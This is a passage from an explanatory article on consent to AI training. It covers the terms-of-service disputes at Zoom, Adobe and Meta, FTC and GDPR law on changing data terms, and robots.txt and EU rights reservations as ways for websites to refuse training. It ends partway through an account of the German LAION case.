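# Consent to AI training: changed terms of service, opt-outs, robots.txt and EU rights reservations

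## What did Zoom, Adobe and Meta change in their terms, and what did people object to?

Consent to AI training concerns whether people agreed to let developers train AI models on material they wrote, drew, said or published, and whether they could refuse. Training means adjusting a model by running large amounts of data through it. Developers cannot easily remove what a model has learned, so refusing after training is much less effective than refusing before it. Companies that run online services hold material that is scarce on the open web, such as recorded meetings and unfinished designs, and users add more every day.

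Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a service, and they often give the company a licence to use the user's content. A privacy policy is a company's public statement of what personal data it collects and how it uses that data. Someone who wants to know what a company may do with a file usually has to read both.

Under opt-in, a company uses a person's data only if they agree, while under opt-out it uses the data unless they refuse. The default is the setting that applies when a person does nothing, so it determines whether the company uses the data of people who never check.

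Much privacy regulation, especially in the United States, relies on notice-and-choice, in which a company discloses its practices and people protect themselves by accepting or declining. This works only if people read the disclosures, which few do, and can realistically decline.

### Zoom, 2023

Zoom rewrote section 10 of its online terms in March 2023. Section 10.2 covered service-generated data, meaning telemetry, usage and diagnostic data and similar records that Zoom's systems produce while people use the product. Under the terms, Zoom owned this data and customers consented to its use for any lawful purpose, including training and tuning algorithms and models.

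Section 10.4 of Zoom's terms dealt with customer content, which covers what people say, show and type in a meeting. The customer granted Zoom a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable licence to use this content for purposes including marketing, analytics and "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing". Safia Kazi, writing for the professional association ISACA, reproduces the clause.

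Hardly anyone remarked on this for four months. The blog FunnyMonkey traced the machine-learning language to the update of 31 March by comparing versions of the terms, but the discussion began only in August, when users of the social network Mastodon pointed to the clause. The most likely explanation for the delay is that people had no particular reason to reread a contract for software they already used. Zoom had also recently begun free trials of two generative AI features, a meeting summariser and a chat-writing tool, which probably made the clause look more alarming in August than it would have in March. FunnyMonkey also asked whether the March update announced a new use of data or described what Zoom was already doing, which the terms did not make clear.

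Zoom corrected itself twice within a week. On 7 August it published a blog post saying that it did not train on audio, video or chat "without customer consent", and it added a similar sentence to section 10.4 of its terms. FunnyMonkey had objected that the post alone was no safeguard, since a company can change its interface without notice and only the terms bind it. The added sentence met that objection but did not define "consent". ISACA asked whether it meant an active and explicit opt-in or whether accepting the long terms counted. If accepting the terms counted, the sentence protected nobody, because everyone who used Zoom had already consented. The blog post added to the confusion by showing how an administrator could switch on the AI features, since agreeing to use a summariser is a different decision from agreeing that recordings may train a model.

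By 11 August Zoom had dropped the consent condition. In its edited post, Zoom (2023) stated that it does not use customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content, such as poll results and whiteboards, to train its own or third parties' AI models. This was a real concession, and it extended the commitment well beyond the three kinds of content in the earlier sentence.

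The new sentence still had limits. Its list covers communications but not the service-generated data in section 10.2. The AI features can still process a meeting to summarise it, which involves no training. Enterprises and customers in regulated fields such as health and education that buy directly from Zoom have separate contracts, which determine their position. The sentence is also in the present tense, describing what Zoom "does not" do, and Zoom had already rewritten the terms once that year while attracting very little attention.

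Zoom's abandoned consent condition relied on an arrangement that other services also use. Account owners and administrators decide whether to enable the AI features, and participants see an on-screen notice, after which they can stay or leave. ISACA points out that a person can join a meeting without a Zoom account, so some participants may never have seen the terms. Others attend because their employer requires it. In a remote medical appointment, the healthcare provider would have consented to the use of what the patient said. FunnyMonkey noted that hosts often have authority over the people they invite, so a host's consent can bind people who are badly placed to object. Zoom's own post said its terms and notices were meant to give customers "notice and choice", but many people in a meeting are not Zoom's customers.

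### Adobe, 2024

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design software, changed its general terms in February 2024, the same month the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against quietly rewriting terms to permit AI training. This change too went largely unnoticed until early June, when a pop-up asked users to accept the updated terms. Users who declined could not keep using the software, and some complained that they could not even uninstall Photoshop without agreeing first. Many of them were professionals with paid subscriptions and work in progress, for whom declining meant missing a deadline.

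The objections centered on section 2.2, which said that Adobe may access, view or listen to a user's content "through both automated and manual methods", though only in limited ways and as the law permits. Its examples were answering support requests, dealing with fraud, security, legal or technical problems, and enforcing the terms. Adobe had made small edits in February, adding the phrase about automated and manual methods and changing "will only" to "may" in a statement about accessing content in limited ways.

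The word "manual" worried people who work under confidentiality agreements, since it meant that an Adobe employee might look at a client's unreleased material. The fear about training came from reading several passages together. Section 2.2 also let automated systems analyse content, using techniques such as machine learning, to improve Adobe's services and software. Elsewhere the terms gave Adobe a licence to reproduce, modify and make derivative works from content to operate or improve those services. Adobe by then sold Firefly, a family of image-generating models that it might want to improve. Nothing in the terms excluded generative AI, so users could fairly read them as allowing training, whatever Adobe intended.

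Adobe denied the intention in a blog post on 6 June, explaining that the update concerned moderation, where it had added more human review because of the growth of generative AI. It said that it did not train Firefly on customer content, only on licensed material, such as images from its Adobe Stock marketplace, and works whose copyright had expired. The post did little to calm people, because the permission was still in the contract. On 10 June Adobe promised to rewrite the terms, and it published the new version on 18 June.

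Adobe's rewritten terms turned its denial into a contractual promise not to train generative AI on customers' content, whether stored on their own computers or in Adobe's cloud. Adobe also said that it does not scan files on users' own machines. The promise excludes work submitted to Adobe Stock, which falls under a separate contributor agreement. Some contributors had already complained that Adobe trained Firefly on images they had uploaded before the product existed. The promise also covers only generative AI. Adobe kept the right to use other kinds of machine learning to improve features such as background removal, and offered an opt-out from its desktop product-improvement programme. It also continued to scan uploads automatically for child sexual abuse material.

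### Meta, 2026

The dispute over Meta's terms began in October 2026 and concerned businesses. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) points out that the public posts of ordinary Facebook and Instagram users were already available for training. The new commercial terms extended beyond Meta's platforms to the websites of companies that use them. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported on the terms on 15 October. According to its account, quoted in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026), business accounts would have to accept the terms if they manage pages or groups, run advertisements, send marketing messages or use Meta's business dashboard. That would include a newspaper with a Facebook page.

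The terms allowed Meta to send crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, to any domain associated with such an account. Meta could then use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, as quoted in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026). The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, set out its objections in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). Continued use of a business account counted as acceptance, and a business that objected had to stop using Meta's products commercially. The terms also let Meta create "test credentials", which the Alliance feared would get Meta's crawlers past registration walls and perhaps paywalls.

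Meta changed the text a day after the first report. On 16 October it removed the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". (Cole places this edit after the later change of date, but Heer was already quoting Nieman Lab's report of it on 19 October.) The News/Media Alliance thought that the revision changed little, and the wording seems to support that view. Meta kept "develop" and "improve", which can easily include training, and did not define "advertising and business products". Legal experts told Nieman Lab that the revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override a website's robots.txt file, in which the site tells crawlers which pages they may fetch (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*).

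Meta said that critics had misunderstood the update's purpose. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on 16 October that it would help Meta "pull accurate information about products for sale on third-party websites" for advertisements and recommendations, and was "not about scraping news sites". EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports that Meta also said the edits did not broaden its existing rights and that site administrators could still use robots.txt. Meta's explanation is plausible, since it was revising its product catalogue terms at the same time and an advertising system needs correct prices. But the crawling clause was not limited to product pages, as it could have been if Meta wanted only product information.

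The publishers' deeper complaint was that they could not realistically decline. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, asked its legal director, Olav Nyhus, why it did not leave Facebook and Instagram. Tomter and Aasen (2026), in *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten*, report his answer that NRK has a duty to reach the public and that the media now depend on these platforms to do it. Nyhus added that third parties own the rights to some of the material on NRK's sites. Leaving is possible for some publishers, such as Fjell-Ljom, a local newspaper in Røros, which plans to delete its Facebook page permanently from January 2027.

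News organisations took the matter to the Oslo District Court, but reports differ on how many. Ortutay and Ciobanu write that the court acted at the request of 180 media companies. Tomter and Aasen, whose employer was one of the applicants, name ten: NRK, TV 2, Schibsted, Amedia, Polaris, Aller, DN, Mentor Medier, NTB and Hordaland Folkeblad. EconoTimes reports that the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) also gave the number as ten. There were therefore ten applicants. The 180 appear to be the companies behind the case, since Cole describes them as supporting it, and MBL refers to the industry "acting collectively" in *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026).

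On 28 October the court granted a temporary injunction barring Meta's Irish subsidiary from changing the commercial terms until a final ruling on whether the change is lawful (order quoted in ABC Nyheter, *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten*, 2026). MBL's chair said the court had agreed that Meta holds a dominant position and that the terms were unreasonable. On 3 November a São Paulo court also issued an injunction, with a daily fine of one million reais, at the request of three Brazilian media associations (Gama, *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, 2026).

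Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), opened an investigation on 30 October. It is examining whether Meta dominates a relevant market and, if so, whether it abuses that position by imposing these terms (CMA, 2026). The CMA is concerned that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta uses their content. It has not decided whether Meta broke the law.

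Meta retreated in steps. The terms were first due to take effect on 30 October, but on 23 October Meta moved the date to 20 November. On 28 October, the day of the Oslo injunction, Stone promised a full consultation with industry groups and said that Meta would delay the terms further if the talks ran past 20 November. The CMA dates the pause from that statement, though it was conditional. Cole credits the *Los Angeles Times* with first reporting the pause, in an article of 3 November. Meta then posted an unconditional notice on its help pages, saying that the updates "will not take effect on November 20, 2026". Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, reports that Meta posted the notice on 5 November and took down the preview of the terms the same day. Meta has not set a new date.

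Meta's existing terms remain in effect during the pause, according to its notice. The existing advertising terms already let the company crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). This gives some support to Meta's claim that the update did not broaden its rights, at least for advertisers, but offers little reassurance to publishers who advertise on Facebook.

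### How the three cases compare

| | Zoom (2023) | Adobe (2024) | Meta (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text permitted | Training on customer content and service-generated data | Automated and human access to content; machine learning to improve services | Crawling websites linked to business accounts; "train" among the uses until 16 October |
| What the company said it did | No training on content without consent; later, no training on it at all | No training of Firefly on customer content; access for moderation | Collecting product information for advertising |
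| How people learned of it | Social media users read the terms four months later | A compulsory pop-up nearly four months later | A news report two weeks before the terms were due to take effect |
| What reversed it | Public criticism, within days | Public criticism, in about two weeks | Publishers' protests, court orders and regulators' pressure; the terms are on hold |

Critics asked what the terms allowed Zoom, Adobe and Meta to do, and each company replied by describing what it did or planned to do. Those descriptions may all have been true, but later managers could still have used the licence in full, so the critics kept asking for changes to the contract. Zoom and Adobe eventually made them. Meta deleted a word and then withdrew the draft, so it has not yet committed itself to narrower terms.

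It is harder to say why Meta acted. The CMA attributes the first delay to its own engagement with the company, and Meta's promise to consult came on the same day as the Oslo injunction, after two weeks of protest from publishers and politicians. Meta's opponents were also organised companies with lawyers and a trade association, whereas Zoom's and Adobe's users could mainly threaten bad publicity. That threat worked quickly in both cases, but it depends on somebody noticing the new terms.

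That dependence makes the three cases a poor guide to how common such clauses are. ISACA found it unclear why Zoom attracted so much criticism when Microsoft's privacy statement also allowed broad uses of personal data, including reviewing some of it by hand to train automated systems. FunnyMonkey mentions that Google had revised its terms a month before the Zoom dispute to match what it was already doing. Zoom's clause stood for four months before it drew public criticism, and there may well be similar clauses that nobody has read closely yet.

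## When is it unlawful to change terms so that user data can train AI?

In the United States, whether a company can lawfully change its terms to train AI on user data depends mostly on what it promised beforehand. No general federal privacy law forbids such training, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises. FTC staff applied this principle to AI in a blog post of 13 February 2024. In the post's title, quoted in the law firm Crowell's client note *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), they warned AI companies that "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service" could break the law.

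The staff described a conflict of interest. AI developers want ever more data, and their users are often the most convenient source, but many developers have promised to protect those users' information. A developer can remove that promise by rewriting its policy, and can avoid a backlash by doing so quietly. The staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as AI training, and tells users only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

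US law treats retroactive and prospective changes to terms very differently. A retroactive change applies new terms to data the company collected under earlier promises, while a prospective change applies only to data it collects afterwards.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice needs to be only one of these to be unlawful.

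The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a letter to Congress:

1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that anybody actually fell for it.
2. The consumer it would mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances. Companies do not answer for far-fetched misreadings.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

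According to the letter, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. So a service that advertises privacy on its front page cannot assume that a contrary clause deep in its terms will correct that claim.

Unfairness concerns harm, whether or not the company misled anyone. The FTC explained the test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994, as a later FTC history of the doctrine notes. It also has three elements:

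1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The first element, substantial injury, is the hardest to establish in privacy cases. The 1980 statement excludes trivial and speculative harm, and emotional distress does not ordinarily count. But a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.

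### Gateway Learning and 1Health

The staff post relied on two earlier cases, neither of which involved AI. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp.* (2004), alleges that in April 2003 the company began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. The company did not revise the policy until 20 June, when it began to permit sharing with "reputable companies" unless customers objected. It did not tell customers about the change, and it kept renting out the older data until about 1 July.

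The FTC alleged that the rentals were deceptive because they broke Gateway's promises about consent and children. It alleged that Gateway's failure to tell customers about the new policy was also deceptive, because the company had promised to do so when its policy changed. Finally, it alleged that applying the new policy to data Gateway already had was unfair.

Gateway settled without admitting a violation. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2004), it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and had to obtain opt-in consent before applying any material policy change to data it already held. Howard Beales, then the FTC's director of consumer protection, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The FTC demanded more than Gateway had promised, since the company's old policy had offered customers only an opt-out from future changes.

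The second case concerned 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, which sold DNA test kits. Until April 2020, its policy allowed it to share customers' data only with their consent or for narrow purposes, such as sending results to a customer's doctor at the customer's direction. Two revisions that year allowed sharing with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers, among others. The new policies also applied to people who had already bought kits, but 1Health did not notify them separately or ask for their consent.

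The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc.* went further than the Gateway case in two ways. The FTC charged 1Health even though the company had reserved the right to change its policy at any time and had declared that continued use counted as agreement. The company also had not yet shared anything under the new terms, but the FTC considered the change unfair because the sharing could start at any time without further notice.

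The FTC's final order, announced in 2023, required 1Health to pay $75,000 and to obtain customers' express consent before sharing health data with third parties. The consent requirement covered data from before and after the policy change. The payment also settled charges about poor security and false promises to delete data, so it is weak evidence of what a company would have to pay for a retroactive change alone.

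*FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with 1Health.io Genetic Testing Firm* (2023), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, objected that the FTC's complaint listed harms that might follow from a leak of genetic data without explaining how the new policy caused any. This objection seems fairly strong. In May 2023 a federal court in Idaho dismissed an FTC complaint against the data broker Kochava because the agency had not shown a significant risk of concrete harm, although the court let an amended complaint proceed in 2024. Gateway and 1Health both settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory in either case, and a large AI developer would have real arguments against it in court.

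### A worked example

Suppose that a messaging service promises to use people's messages only to deliver them, and later rewrites its policy to allow AI training.

The first case concerns messages that users sent before the service posted a new policy without telling them. If training began before the new policy was posted, the facts resemble Gateway's early rentals and the natural charge is deception. The promise was express, so the FTC would presume that it was material, and reasonable users would have believed it. If training began only after the new policy was posted, the two precedents point towards unfairness instead. Users could not avoid the injury, because they did not know about the change and cannot remove their messages from a trained model. The service could have got much of the benefit by asking permission, which weakens any argument that the benefits outweigh the harm.

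Substantial injury would be harder to show. Gateway's customers received sales calls and junk mail, but most people whose messages trained a model would never notice any effect. The FTC would probably argue that the model could reproduce private messages and that many people face this risk. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

If a service asks first and trains only on the old messages of people who expressly agree, an accurate request misleads nobody, and people can avoid any injury by refusing. The Gateway order expressly left this route open. The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the 1Health case gives some idea of what the agency would accept as consent. Under that order, agreement must be freely given, specific and informed, and must follow a disclosure separate from the terms of service and the privacy policy. The company must offer a simple way to withdraw, and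 consent is invalid if it is obtained through an interface that undermines people's choice. This definition binds only 1Health and concerns disclosure to third parties, but a service that met it would be in a strong position.

Even then, someone who withdraws consent could keep their messages out of future models, but probably not out of models already trained on them. Neither precedent covers conversations in which only one person agrees, either. The cautious course would be to use only what the consenting person wrote.

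A service can most easily justify training on messages that users send after clear notice. It has replaced its old promise before they write, so they can decide what to send or move to another service. The Gateway order restricted policy changes only for data collected before the new policy was posted. The notice has to reach users, because those who never see it will still be acting on the old promise. The service would also have to separate old messages from new ones, which takes some care when a new message quotes an old one.

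### How far the warning reaches

The post is guidance from staff in two FTC offices, not a rule, and the Commission would still have to prove every element of deception or unfairness in a particular case. Its wording also varies in strength. In one passage such an amendment "may" be unlawful, while in another a business "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments" after it has collected the data. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, had taken the firmer position when the FTC announced the 1Health settlement.

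Crowell also adopts the firmer reading and tells companies to announce changes explicitly and never apply them retroactively. This advice is prudent but stricter than the post and the two orders. The orders allow a company to use old data in new ways if people expressly consent.

A more serious limit is that the law protects promises already made to users, so a company whose policy was broad from the start breaks no promise when it begins training. Katie Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told VentureBeat that many updates just spell out rights the company already had, and suggested that Zoom's 2023 change was one of them. If that is right, the post gives users of such services very little protection, and it gives new services a reason to promise as little as possible.

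The financial risk is also low at first, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 and individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. In 2023, a company that broke a final order faced a penalty of up to $50,120 for each violation.

### What the FTC has done since

The post was still on the FTC's website at the end of May 2026, though other AI posts from the same period were gone. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them written while Khan was chair, and removed at least three more about AI later that year. The current leadership may agree with the post that remains, or may simply not have got round to deleting it.

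The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a retroactive change that allowed AI training, though it has brought cases about training. Gardner pointed to its May 2023 settlements with Amazon and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, over what they told users about using data for training. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Losing a model would deter an AI developer much more than the sums in Gateway or 1Health.

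The closest recent case involves the dating app OkCupid. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) dates the proposed settlement with the FTC to 30 March 2026. According to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026), the image-recognition company Clarifai needed large datasets for training and approached an OkCupid founder in 2014. OkCupid gave it nearly three million user photos, with demographic and location data.

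OkCupid's privacy policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and related businesses. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) explains that Clarifai was none of these, because it paid nothing, provided no services and signed no agreement about the data, although OkCupid's founders had allegedly invested in it. The FTC therefore charged OkCupid with deception, alleging that it had broken a promise still in its policy, and did not need the more contestable argument about retroactive changes.

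The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It includes no financial penalty and does not directly address the photos that Clarifai received. The case suggests that the present FTC will still enforce privacy promises when the data goes to an AI company, but the settlement came about twelve years after Clarifai received the photos.

On 15 May 2026, X, formerly Twitter, asked the FTC to set aside or modify a 2022 privacy order. *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that X says the order blocks its AI work, even though its Grok model already trains on US users' posts by default. The FTC opened the petition for public comment on 3 June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has urged the FTC to refuse, and *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*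 (Budington, 2026) argues that a change of name should not free the company from its obligations.

### The EU and the UK

European law starts from a different question. A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, whatever it did or didn't promise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six:

- the person's consent
- performing a contract with the person
- complying with a legal obligation
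- protecting someone's vital interests
- carrying out a public task
- the legitimate interests of the company or a third party

The UK GDPR has the same six legal bases for processing personal data as the EU's. A 2025 statute added a seventh, for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, but that basis does not cover commercial AI training.

The GDPR does not generally require explicit consent to use personal data, contrary to what Cole (2026) says in *Here's How to Object to Meta's AI Training*. Explicit consent matters in narrower situations, including as one of several ways to justify using sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

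A company that relies on legitimate interests must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override it. If it passes this test, it can start training without asking for consent, but it must inform people. They can in effect opt out by objecting on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

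Meta used this basis to train AI on the public posts and comments of adults on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU regulator, and announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. A German consumer association then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the plan. The court refused on 23 May 2025, a few days before training began.

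The Cologne judges accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. In weighing this interest against users' rights, they considered that Meta would use only public posts and that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling came in interim proceedings after a summary review, so other courts may reach a different conclusion. It would also be difficult to extend to the messaging service in the example above, because what helped Meta most was that the posts were public, and private messages are not.

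The GDPR limits new uses of data that a company collected for another purpose, but unlike the Gateway order, it does not generally require the company to get opt-in consent before applying a new policy to old data. A European user's old posts may therefore be used for training unless the user objects. An American whose service promised not to train on old posts might have a better claim, at least in theory, but an American without such a promise has neither that claim nor the right to object.

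The difference is visible in Meta's settings. Cole found no option to object to AI training when using a US location. The option appeared when Cole connected through London, but selecting it led to an error message that the form was available only in certain regions. This may have been because the account was American. Users in the UK and EU said they filled in a form asking for their reasons and then received an email approving their objection.

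In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless people's own interests override theirs. The proposal would also make the right to object unconditional, so people would no longer have to give reasons tied to their situation. Refusing would be easier, but the proposal would confirm the legal basis that Meta already uses and still let companies train on the data of anyone who doesn't object.

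## How can a website refuse AI training, and does the refusal bind anyone?

People who publish on their own websites usually have no contract with the companies that copy their pages, so they have no terms to accept or decline. They can only post a refusal that crawlers can read, usually in a robots.txt file, which gives crawlers instructions. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as a formal specification in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, although EU copyright law can give the file legal effect.

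### How robots.txt works

A site that wants to stay in search engines but refuse AI training might publish this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

A compliant crawler fetches robots.txt before anything else and looks for the group of lines under its own name. The first group is for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. Every path on the site begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" is a request that GPTBot stay away from the whole site.

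The second group applies the same request to CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers who never visit a site can still train on the archive's copy of it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's Llama.

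The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. "Allow: /" lets these crawlers fetch everything, and the Content-Signal line is a request not to train on it. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced this line in 2025. It covers how a page is used after a crawler fetches it, so a search engine can still index the site. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a crawler that does not recognise the line will probably skip it, as Google's software does with unfamiliar lines.

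A site owner has to know a crawler's name to block it without blocking others. The sample file lets Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetch every page, because ClaudeBot falls into the asterisk group. Changing "Allow" to "Disallow" there would block ClaudeBot but also search engines. Many real files also omit some AI crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed websites in Germany and four nearby countries. Depending on the country, 20% to 42% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name listed only one company's crawlers.

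A robots.txt file also applies only to the site that publishes it. If someone reposts a photograph on another site, that site's file governs the copy. A new rule also doesn't affect pages that crawlers have already collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the sampled text from before 2024 came from pages that their domains had barred Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025.

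On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they will read a robots.txt group called `__usage_ai-training` as a site's general preference about training. This partly solves the naming problem, because a site can use one entry instead of a list of crawlers. The proposal comes from a draft that Anthropic's Kevin Kelley submitted to the IETF. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that have pledged support.

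Sasson reported on 1 November that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet begun to honour the new group. A group that uses an asterisk to address all crawlers does not count as this signal, so every site that wants to use it must edit its robots.txt file. The companies will also interpret the signal differently. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will cover "grounding", in which the Gemini chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question. The scheme remains voluntary, and Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers still depend on each company to keep its word.

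The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), a purpose-built alternative that has existed for some years, lets a site declare that it reserves its rights over text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data. The site makes the declaration in a separate file or in information attached to its pages. The declaration is addressed to everyone, so the owner doesn't need to list crawlers. Few sites use it. Lawenda found that it was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any of the five countries.

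### Do crawlers obey?

Measured compliance with robots.txt depends heavily on which crawlers researchers watch. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied traffic to 36 websites at their university over 40 days in early 2025, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Marketing bots that analyse sites' search rankings complied most and search engine crawlers were among those that complied least, with AI assistants and AI data scrapers in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

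Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* by recording which AI crawlers visited their own websites. Seven crawlers obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. Kim and colleagues point out that ByteDance had never promised Bytespider would comply.

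These findings are compatible because the two teams measured different sets of bots. Kim and colleagues included many kinds of bot. YisouSpider, a search crawler, produced 16% of the traffic they measured, while GPTBot and ClaudeBot together produced about 0.25%. Liu and colleagues mostly observed crawlers run by large companies with public promises to keep. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite both studies as evidence that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl follow robots.txt.

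Kim and colleagues found that some bots use the name of a respectable crawler, so a site's logs can wrongly show that crawler breaking the rules. This may explain some of the remaining difference. Bot operators also have more reason to break strict rules, since obeying a ban means giving up the page's content, while slowing a bot down loses them little.

AI assistants that fetch a page because a user asked a question are a separate case, and the evidence that they comply is weaker. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta obeyed robots.txt. But of the 23 third-party assistant crawlers tested, 20 never fetched the file and only one fetched and obeyed it.

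*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) covers the fetchers that three companies offer through their APIs, tested between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers did not request it. Requesting the file does not prove that a fetcher obeys it, but a fetcher that never reads the file can hardly be following it. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary Mac browser, so site owners had no name for it to list in robots.txt.

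The result for OpenAI appears to conflict with the earlier one for ChatGPT. OpenAI may have changed its practice in the meantime, or its programming interface may work differently from the ChatGPT app.

Fetching a page to answer a question is not training, and a company can reasonably compare it to a person opening a browser. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on users' conversations, text from a site that blocked GPTBot could reach the next model through a chat in which the assistant had looked it up. Liu and colleagues found that Meta used the same crawler names for training and for its assistant, so a site could not refuse one and allow the other.

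### What EU law adds

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives legal force to some refusals that would otherwise be only requests. Its Article 4 allows anyone, including a commercial AI developer, to copy works for text and data mining without permission, as long as they have lawful access. Under Article 4(3), this exception does not apply to works whose use was "expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A developer who copies a reserved work without a licence or another exception infringes copyright.

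The reservation belongs to the rightholder, who often does not run the website. A photographer whose pictures appear on an agency's site may have no control over its robots.txt.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to identify and comply with rights reservations (Article 53(1)(c)). A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Its signatories promise to follow robots.txt and other protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that are widely used and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with copyright law. Rights reservations made in other appropriate forms remain valid.

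The European Commission has been trying to settle which protocols are generally agreed. It held a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026, but Lawenda reports that it had published no list by October. *Copyright & AI* (De Champris, 2026), an article on a technology industry association's blog, says the delay followed a June workshop at which participants disagreed. The article also says that the Commission postponed the second workshop and that none of the seven options under discussion is fit for purpose.

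De Champris objects especially to refusals stored inside individual files, because people can alter this information and websites routinely strip it out. The association's members would have to obey every method of refusal the Commission adopts, so they have an interest in a short list. The weakness is still real, but robots.txt, which De Champris prefers, gives a photographer no way to refuse when the picture is on somebody else's site.

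### What counts as machine-readable

Without a list, courts have had to decide which refusals count. The leading German case concerns LAION, a non-profit association that compiled a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures. An image agency had offered it on a website that said, in ordinary language, that such use was prohibited.

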